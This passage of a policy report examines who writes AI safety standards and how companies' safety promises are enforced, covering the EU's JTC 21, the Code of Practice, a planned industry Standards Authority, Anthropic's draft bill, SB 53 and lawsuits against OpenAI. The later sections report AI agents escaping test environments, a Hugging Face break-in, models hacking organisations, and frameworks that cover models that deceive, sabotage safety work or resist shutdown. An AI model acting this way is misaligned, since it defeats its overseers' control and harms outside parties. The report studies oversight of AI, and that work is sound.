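Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, looked at how consumer groups and trade unions manage this in JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, run it jointly. She interviewed only a small number of people, before the Act had passed, so her paper is better evidence of the obstacles than of how common each one is today. It describes four ways in:

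| Way in | Who can use it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A national committee that follows JTC 21 | Depends on the country | Company representatives usually outnumber and outvote everyone else |
| Public comments | Anyone who registers with a national body | Short window; the national body decides whether to pass a comment on |
| Liaison organisation | Groups with member organisations in at least four countries | No vote; under a quarter of the relevant groups surveyed met the condition |
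| EU-funded representative | One organisation each for consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses | No vote; needs backing from organisations in two-thirds of EU countries |

### What a seat costs

Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) on the committee, estimated that the work takes two to ten hours a month for each standard. A standard in a new field such as AI takes about five years, so following one takes about 120 to 600 hours. At €50 an hour, a rate chosen only for illustration, an expert's time would cost €6,000 to €30,000. Following ten standards might therefore cost as much as €300,000, which would be much harder for a union to afford than for Microsoft.

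Participants also have to attend regularly. Consumer groups lost their standing in some national committees by missing meetings, and the committees then disregarded what they said. None of the civil society groups Galvagna surveyed outside the committee was certain it could spare the time.

Companies can pay people to work on standards full-time, which helps explain why they outnumber civil society on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members in January 2025 and classed 55% as working for companies or consultancies and 9% as civil society. The committee doesn't generally publish its members' names, so this count may contain mistakes.

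Part of the imbalance comes from a lack of interest. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, the EU-funded consumer body, asked a coalition of fifteen groups working on AI policy how to reword some vague requirements in the AI Act, and none replied. Funding more seats wouldn't help much if no groups wanted to take part.

### What outsiders get for their work

The ETUC commented on one 60-page standard, and its suggestions appeared in a single footnote. ANEC worked on another standard for six years and changed one line. But David Filip, an expert on the same committee, told Galvagna that even industry's own technologists are lucky to get one to three lines into a final text.

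Cases where industry's interests clearly differed from the public's are better evidence that its majority matters. ANEC gathered evidence from burns hospitals that the usual surface temperatures of household appliances were unsafe, but industry representatives still preferred to write those temperatures into the standard. Giovannini believes this was because safer materials cost more. In another case, a group drawn mainly from Europe's five dominant lift manufacturers chose a colour contrast for lift buttons that was too low for visually impaired people. The Commission refused to recognise that standard, so a public authority can catch a bad standard if it takes the final recognition step seriously.

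The experts on JTC 21 avoid deciding how much risk is acceptable because they think lawmakers should decide. More seats for civil society would not solve this deeper problem. James Davenport, a BSI representative, gave the example of software that shortlists job applicants. The law doesn't specify whether the list should have equal numbers of men and women, match the pool of applicants or follow some other pattern, but the software has to apply some rule. The committee writes procedures and paperwork instead of setting that rule, so the company ends up choosing it.

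A union representative can still influence what the procedures cover. Saint-Aubin got an ISO group on trustworthy AI to consider decent work when planning its agenda, although most members were thinking about industry and innovation. In a group writing a standard on biased algorithms, people without a computing background suggested an annex on how bias differs between cultures. These changes gave auditors more to ask about but did not set a limit on risk.

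### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The EU needed rules for the most capable models sooner than a formal committee could write them. JTC 21's first standard for the AI Act came out more than three and a half years after the Commission's draft request. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI took a little over nine months, from September 2024 to July 2025.

Independent experts chosen by the European Commission's AI Office wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They chaired four working groups and published three drafts for comment. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, took part in the process but didn't vote on the text.

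The chairs also held separate workshops with the companies that build the models. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and a German group, LobbyControl, complained that this gave developers much better access than everyone else. The chairs had good reason to consult developers, who knew which tests were feasible, and the Code would achieve little if they refused to sign it. But this justifies asking them technical questions, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a private workshop stayed technical.

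Civil rights groups got less of what they wanted in later drafts. The second draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third moved discrimination to a list of further risks to consider, and the final Code kept it off the compulsory list. Groups worried about catastrophe did better because the risks they cared about most stayed on the compulsory list.

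The choice of chairs may explain some of this. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about catastrophic risks for years, was one of the chairs responsible for the safety chapter. The AI Office also published no further draft between March and the final text in July, so most participants could not comment on the last changes.

### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that could move even faster. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, models the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a *self-regulatory body*, an organisation that an industry runs or funds to set and enforce rules for its members.

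Under his plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. The industry would provide most of the money, and the federal government would oversee the body.

The government-backed version stalled. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026), the White House drafted an executive order, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new AI rules, and officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead with the group without government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for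 Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027.

The Authority's reported tasks are to:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group was still debating whether the Authority should also test models itself. A US government centre already does some of this testing, but some members think it has too few resources.

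Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had set out what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules. By early December the companies did not appear to have announced a launch date, a chief executive or a list of members.

The comparison with FINRA makes the new Authority look stronger than it would be. American law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the industry. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA works only because of this oversight, which the new Authority would lack. A developer could presumably leave the Authority if it disliked a ruling.

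The White House gave the companies some encouragement on September 29, when their leaders signed a voluntary but "morally binding" accord there that approves regular meetings to set safety standards. The approval matters because competition law can forbid rivals from making agreements that limit what they sell. The next morning, the Federal Trade Commission revealed an investigation into several of the companies that had signed. Austin suggests that the administration could tolerate standards it likes while threatening the companies over any slowdown it opposes.

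### Who would sit on the board

None of the published plans reserves a seat for workers, users or civil society. Hassabis proposed a board that includes independent technical experts and people from open-source AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that he wanted a majority of independent members, alongside representatives of industry and government. An expert who is independent of Google would not necessarily represent the content moderators, teachers or nurses whose jobs AI is changing.

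The names under discussion in September included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, were possible scientific advisers. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject as well as anyone, but both would need to stay out of some decisions because the Authority would certify auditors, which could include METR, and set rules for OpenAI.

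Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting an earlier offer by AI companies to write standards with governments, provided that governments and civil society took part and the standards were enforceable. The September plan met neither condition.

### Whether the companies should write their own rules

The first argument for the Authority is that it could act quickly. Hassabis wants to update the tests about every three months, which no formal committee could do. Testing also takes a lot of computing power and people who understand the newest models, and the developers have both. If all three companies had to wait for test results, none would lose business to the others by waiting. Hassabis says the Authority could even coordinate a slowdown.

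The obvious objection is that companies that write the tests can choose ones their models already pass, and could prefer rules that are cheap for them and expensive for everyone else. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere has its own interests here, since it competes with all three companies and its safety framework came last in SaferAI's comparison.

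Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, so a start-up or university would have nothing to do. That helps, but the Authority would decide where the frontier begins, and a small company whose model crossed the line would face the same tests as Google with far fewer people to deal with them. Hassabis also wants companies to fix serious flaws found after release, which would be difficult for developers of open models because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This is also a fair reason to test open models more carefully before release. Wallstreetcn reported that Meta and many open-model developers weren't expected to be in the first round of evaluations, so three competitors could settle the rules before Meta and the others had to follow them.

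Developers' expertise is more useful for designing the tests than for setting the pass mark, which depends mostly on how much risk other people are willing to bear.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies also help write laws, usually in private. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been sharing with a few congressional offices. Safety advocates, many of whom had considered Anthropic an ally, were furious.

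According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, with thresholds like those in California's SB 53. Independent evaluators would check developers' models, and the developers could pay them. The bill would also *preempt*, or override, state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

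The critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from both parties already before Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collected their main complaints:

- Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- A court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but was not told to consider the harm of leaving it on sale, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out.
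- State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, so a dangerous model might become harder to stop than it is now.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

Hashim also found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

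Anthropic responded within days. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it to make clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He promised much less on the other main complaints. He defended a meaningful burden of proof for blocking a model and said Anthropic looked forward to "continuing the dialogue". He thought it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds, but proposed no new ones. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

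Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on December 7. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese report that includes a translation of his post, he conceded that the override of state laws was too broad. He said federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed, and he promised to support mandatory audits and evaluators with access similar to employees'. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he had not read the draft himself and thought his team had gone beyond its task.

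The criticism very probably led to the promise to rewrite, since Cimino was answering the critics point by point. It is a clearer success than most in this report, though so far the only result is a promise. The advocates were able to criticize the text because it leaked. Anthropic had shown it to lawmakers but not to the groups that would have quickly found the problems.

### Consultation and shared decisions

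Companies and public bodies tend to describe both *consultation* and *shared decision-making* as "working with stakeholders". Outsiders who are consulted give their views and somebody else decides, while outsiders who share in decision-making can change or stop a decision that the other participants would prefer. Four questions help to tell the two apart.

When a standards body publishes the comments it receives, with names, anyone can check whether a clause that appeared in the final draft came from a company's submission. Private workshops and confidential drafts make this impossible.

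Does the body writing the standard give reasons when it rejects a comment? Formal committees usually record a response to each comment, but they circulate the responses only among their members. The ETUC would have learned more from a published sentence explaining why each rejected suggestion was turned down than from its footnote. A written reason such as "too expensive" also gives campaigners something to dispute.

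The voting rule matters as much as the number of voting seats outsiders hold. Suppose the Standards Authority had a board of 15, with three seats for workers, consumers and civil society. If eight votes were enough to weaken a safety test, the other 12 members could ignore those three. If it took 13 votes, the three could block the change together. It would be sensible to apply the higher threshold only to changes that weaken a test, because a small group that could block everything might also stop useful improvements.

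Ten full-time outside experts at $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, not much more than one AAL-2 audit of a single company. The industry levy that funds the rest of the Authority's budget could also fund these experts, provided that unions and consumer groups chose their own representatives and companies couldn't stop paying representatives they disliked.

The three companies could put all of this into the Authority's founding rules before it opens. If they refuse to share votes, civil society groups could ask for the right to publish a dissent in the same document as each standard. Legislators considering copying a standard into law would then see the objections.

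## Making promises enforceable

The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would specify how developers should carry out promises they have already made. Developers have made many public promises about safety since 2023, and researchers have checked some of them.

### The White House and Seoul promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight commitments, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting on what the models can and can't do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents, rather than leaks or press reports, showed that it had met the criterion.

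The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest with 13% (four points).

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned 8 points between them out of a possible 48 for all 16 companies, and the other 11 scored zero. It is hard to know how bad this is, because a company that guards its weights well has some reason not to describe how, and only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish anything. Some of the signatories also develop few models of their own, so they had little to guard.

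The wording also made the promises easy to keep. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so it didn't apply to a new model that only matched GPT-4. Companies also promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which almost any company could claim to have done. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. They also suggest that companies report after six months on what they did, especially anything they wouldn't have done without the promise.

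The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check because they required each company to publish a safety framework by a deadline. Twenty companies eventually signed, and METR has counted twelve with published frameworks, so eight had not met this basic requirement. xAI published a draft on the first day of the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but published it after six. SaferAI gave most of the published frameworks low scores, although its criteria go beyond what the Seoul text requires.

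### Companies rewrite their frameworks

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group.

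Besides the problem of less careful rivals, Anthropic pointed out that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that tests of dangerous abilities were too crude to show clearly when a model had crossed a line. These reasons are respectable, but competitors were also racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and got much credit for it. Anthropic also added new duties, including regular public reports on the risks of its models and, in some cases, outside review of those reports.

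OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as one of the risks that could hold back a model, and said its usage rules and misuse investigations would deal with that risk better. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another developer released a High-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

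Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to persuasion in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework, along with a discussion of models that might resist being shut down. So the changes haven't all been in one direction, and a company that could never revise its framework would be stuck with some bad rules from 2023.

Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI had to agree to the changes. In most legal systems, a bare promise to the public isn't a contract. American courts usually enforce a promise only if someone gave something in return, and the White House gave the companies nothing but its approval.

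### The Bangladesh Accord

The clothing industry has the best-known example of outsiders turning a safety promise into a contract. On April 24, 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Large cracks had appeared the day before. The shops and the bank on the lower floors closed, but factory managers ordered their workers back inside.

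Auditors working under a European buyers' scheme had visited at least two of the factories in the building without warning about its structure. The scheme's organisers said afterwards that its audits didn't cover structural safety. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, Pakistan, had killed more than 250 people, a few weeks after the factory was certified under SA8000, a respected labour standard. In both cases, buyers had documents showing that the factories had been checked.

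Within weeks of the collapse, clothing brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers. It worked like this:

1. Engineers who answered to an independent chief inspector examined each factory, and the Accord published what they found.
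2. The factory agreed to a repair plan with deadlines.
3. The brands had to make sure the factory could afford the repairs, for example through loans or better prices.
4. If the factory still refused, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it.
5. If a brand didn't do its part, the unions could complain to a committee on which brands and unions had equal votes. After that, they could go to arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

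The brands funded all this, each paying up to $500,000 a year depending on how much it bought. No brand chose or paid its own inspector, which is similar to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

The first round of inspections found more than 80,000 hazards. Most factories missed their first deadlines, but they had completed over 90% of the repairs by 2020, when a local body took over the inspections. The unions took two brands to arbitration in 2016. Both settled, one for $2.3 million, most of which went towards repairs.

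It is harder to say how much of this was due to the binding contract. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in which unions had no comparable power to enforce the brands' promises. The Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs by the end of 2018. Many factories sold to brands in both schemes, so the Accord's inspectors may have done part of the Alliance's work. Even so, the figure suggests that publicity and the threat of losing customers could achieve a lot without arbitrators. Arbitration probably helped most with brands that would otherwise have lost interest after a year or two.

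The measured effects on workers are encouraging. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023) used labour force surveys to compare garment workers with other workers in Bangladesh before and after the disaster, and estimated that working conditions improved by about 0.8 standard deviations. This estimate includes the effects of a higher minimum wage and everything else that followed the collapse. Laura Boudreau (2024) ran an experiment in 84 factories that supplied Alliance brands. The law required factories to have a safety committee of workers and managers, and the brands enforced this requirement at some of the factories before others. Enforcement improved compliance and slightly improved safety, with most of the gains at well-managed factories.

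### What Hollywood writers won

In 2023 about 11,500 film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. The agreement that ended the strike allowed AI, but studios promised not to treat its output as a writer's work when deciding credit and pay, not to require writers to use it, and to tell writers if any material they were given was AI-generated. Studios also had to meet the writers' union at least twice a year, if it asked, to discuss how they were using AI. Later that year, the actors' union won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of performers.

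If a studio breaks these terms, the union can file a grievance and take it to arbitration, so a writer doesn't have to sue a studio that she hopes will hire her again. The agreement ran until May 1, 2026, so the studios couldn't quietly change it the way a developer can change a promise on its website.

The writers didn't win everything. The two sides couldn't agree on whether studios may use old scripts to train AI, so the union only reserved its right to argue that they may not. The studios were also customers of AI companies, so they gave up only some ways of using a tool, which is a much smaller concession than giving up the right to build it.

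### An accord with an AI developer

The Accord's unions had contracts with the brands, not the factories, and the factories complied because they depended on the brands' money. An AI developer resembles the factory, and the large customers and cloud companies it depends on resemble the brands. An agreement could therefore bind the developer directly or bind the companies that pay it.

| | Bangladesh Accord | A possible version for AI |
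|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Clothing brands | Several developers, or their largest customers |
| Who can enforce it | Two union federations | A recognised union, and nonprofits as full parties |
| Who inspects | Engineers under an independent chief inspector | Auditors whom the developer doesn't choose |
| What the public sees | Each factory's hazards and repair deadlines | Conclusions and deadlines, with dangerous details kept back |
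| What happens after a refusal | All the brands stop buying | Customers stop buying, or the developer holds back the model |
| How disputes end | Binding arbitration | Binding arbitration, with a first ruling in weeks |

Speed would matter much more than it did in Bangladesh. The two arbitration cases there took more than a year, and in that time a developer would have replaced the model in dispute. An arbitrator would need the power to order a short delay while the case went on, and developers would probably fight this clause hardest.

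It is also hard to find someone who can sign an agreement with a company and enforce it. The Accord's nonprofits signed only as witnesses and couldn't enforce it. The union at Google DeepMind might be able to sign for its members if it wins recognition, but Google would have to agree to bargain over safety. Nonprofits could offer to call off a campaign in return for a company's promises, which should be enough to make a contract. If several rivals promised to hold back products together, the parties would also need advice on competition law.

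Repairs to a model are also harder to verify than repairs to a building. An engineer can see whether a factory has installed a fire door, but nobody can yet inspect a model and confirm that it will never break out of a test environment. An AI accord would do better to start with things an inspector can confirm, such as who has access to the weights, whether monitoring was on during a test, and whether the company ran every evaluation it promised.

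The brands also had a stronger motive to sign. More than a thousand people had died making their clothes, and newspapers all over the world had printed photographs of their labels in the rubble. AI developers haven't faced anything like that.

### Fines under SB 53

A law can make a promise binding without anyone bargaining for it. California's SB 53 codifies "voluntary commitments", according to a press release on the California Senate website. A large developer must now follow its own published framework. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it.

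The fine is a weak deterrent. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that the Attorney General will sue over a skipped test and win the maximum of $1 million, the expected fine is $100,000. Delaying a major model by a week to run the test could easily cost more. The fine would be a stronger deterrent if a court counted many violations, or if customers and investors took a ruling as proof that the company can't be trusted.

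The first public accusation came about a month after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

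OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and that its tests suggested this model couldn't. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release, which seems right whichever interpretation is correct. The Attorney General's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

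SB 53 also played little part in the state's response to the Hugging Face break-in. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anybody was complying with the law.

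An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the break-in. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Attorneys general got much more out of OpenAI when it needed something from them. OpenAI began as a charity, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware have a duty to protect charitable assets. A petition on the San Francisco Foundation website had asked California's attorney general to investigate and sue. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into an ordinary company with shareholders, and one of its investors, SoftBank, could cut its investment by $10 billion if this didn't happen by the end of 2025. Either attorney general could have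 delayed the plan in court.

They let it go ahead in October 2025 on several conditions:

- The nonprofit foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and may not weigh shareholders' profits against it.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to hold back a model, even one that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow.
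- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- The company must tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to this arrangement.

These terms are stronger than anything in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework because OpenAI can't change them by editing its website. Their weakness is that nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the deal, so the same people would mostly be overseeing themselves. It isn't publicly known whether the committee has ever used its power to hold back a model.

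Outsiders can ask an attorney general to enforce such terms but usually can't do it themselves. Elon Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. In May 2026 a jury decided he had waited too long to sue, ArcaMax reports. The same month a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to investigate possible conflicts of interest in one of OpenAI's contracts.

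### California sues OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the company and the foundation over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws much older than SB 53. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other deals with *public nuisances*, activities that interfere with rights the whole community shares, such as a factory poisoning a river.

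Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure conditions under constant watch, while it was breaking its internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. He says the company learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

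OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major lab has found. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Anthropic's finding that its models had hacked into three organisations supports Pusateri's point about other labs. It might persuade a judge that the problem is hard, but it isn't a defence against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people and what it knew at the time.

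The suit seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against each of two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count misleading statements instead of incidents. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The total was that high because the company had sent out so many deceptive brochures and messages. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged violations.

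The court orders he seeks could matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests properly and let somebody check, and OpenAI would risk being held in contempt if it disobeyed. No court has ruled yet, and the case could take years or end in a settlement, which might suit safety advocates if it included an outside monitor.

Boone reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. In its June suit, the Florida Attorney General's office also asks the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. A chief executive may find personal liability harder to ignore than a fine the company pays.

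### Suits by nonprofits and families

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a single case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites several incidents, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits want court orders rather than damages. An advantage of suing all the companies at once is that an order binding every leading American developer wouldn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. But the nonprofits may struggle to get such an order, because since 2004 private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they themselves lost money or property.

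Other plaintiffs have tried to enforce a company's promises directly. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii says he wants a court to pause OpenAI's products there until the company restores that commitment and follows its own safety framework. OpenAI made the promise to the public in general, so he would have to show why it owed him anything.

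Suits over an injury have a stronger legal basis. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26. They alleged that the chatbot had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI had rushed the model's release. They asked for damages and for court orders requiring measures including age checks, parental controls and regular audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI denies that it caused his death, and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

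OpenAI changed its product quickly:

- **August 26:** On the day of the suit, it acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and said that parental controls were coming.
- **September 16:** It announced a system to estimate users' ages and treat likely minors differently.
- **September 29:** It launched parental controls, which include alerts to parents if a teenager seems to be in serious distress.

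No court had ordered any of this. The timing makes it very likely that the suit and its news coverage at least sped up the parental controls. The suit is less likely to account for the whole programme, because OpenAI had announced break reminders and work on detecting distress on August 4, three weeks before the Raines sued. In September, the Federal Trade Commission also opened an inquiry into chatbots and children.

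The attorneys general were also pressing OpenAI while deciding whether to approve its restructuring. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, wrote to the company's board on September 5 about how its products interact with children. OpenAI needed their consent within weeks, so it had a strong reason to appear responsive.

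The Raines got some of what they had asked for before a trial, but not the independent monitor, so parents have to rely on OpenAI's word that the alerts work. More families have sued since. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a mother in Canada seeks court-ordered safeguards for other users and damages over her daughter's death.

Such suits require a victim and a plausible chain of events from the product to the injury. They are therefore useful against harms that have already happened, but a family can't sue over a pandemic that a badly guarded model might one day help cause.

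### When promises become risky to make

All this enforcement has an awkward side effect. Compare two sentences that a developer might put in its framework:

> We will run five named tests on every new model, and will not release one that fails any of them.

> We use appropriate testing to inform our release decisions.

If a company promises to run a specific test and then skips it, the promise could cost it a million dollars under SB 53 and provide evidence for a deception suit. A vaguer promise is very hard to break, so a cautious lawyer will prefer it. A law that punishes broken promises can therefore lead companies to make vaguer ones. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests the same problem, since OpenAI's defence rested partly on wording it called ambiguous.

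SB 53 leaves companies free to do this. A California Assembly committee's analysis noted that the bill doesn't "prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. They only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project described the law to Nolan as a very low floor, because a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

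Legislators can fix much of this by requiring frameworks to include specific content, as New York will do with its RAISE Act. Kodama and Chen point out that the act also gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to name the attackers they mean to stop, so a framework that promised only "industry-leading security" would not meet it.

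A law could require every framework to name its tests, the result that would stop a release, and the person who decides, while letting the company choose and update the tests. The usual objection is that detailed rules go out of date, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing a particular test into a statute, but a much weaker one against a requirement that lets companies update their tests. California hasn't settled how much detail to demand, and the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote lists this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

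In August, OpenAI asked California to add specific duties to SB 53, including monitoring models during training and testing, though it had lobbied against the bill a year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, who thinks such rules may be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. The worry about small companies is reasonable, but legislators could add the duties and keep SB 53's revenue threshold, which already exempts small companies from the stricter rules.

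They could also set lower fines for companies that report their own broken promises. A company that does so within a week, and explains how it will fix the problem, might pay a tenth of what it would pay for hiding the breach. Its lawyers would then have less reason to object to the sentence about five named tests.
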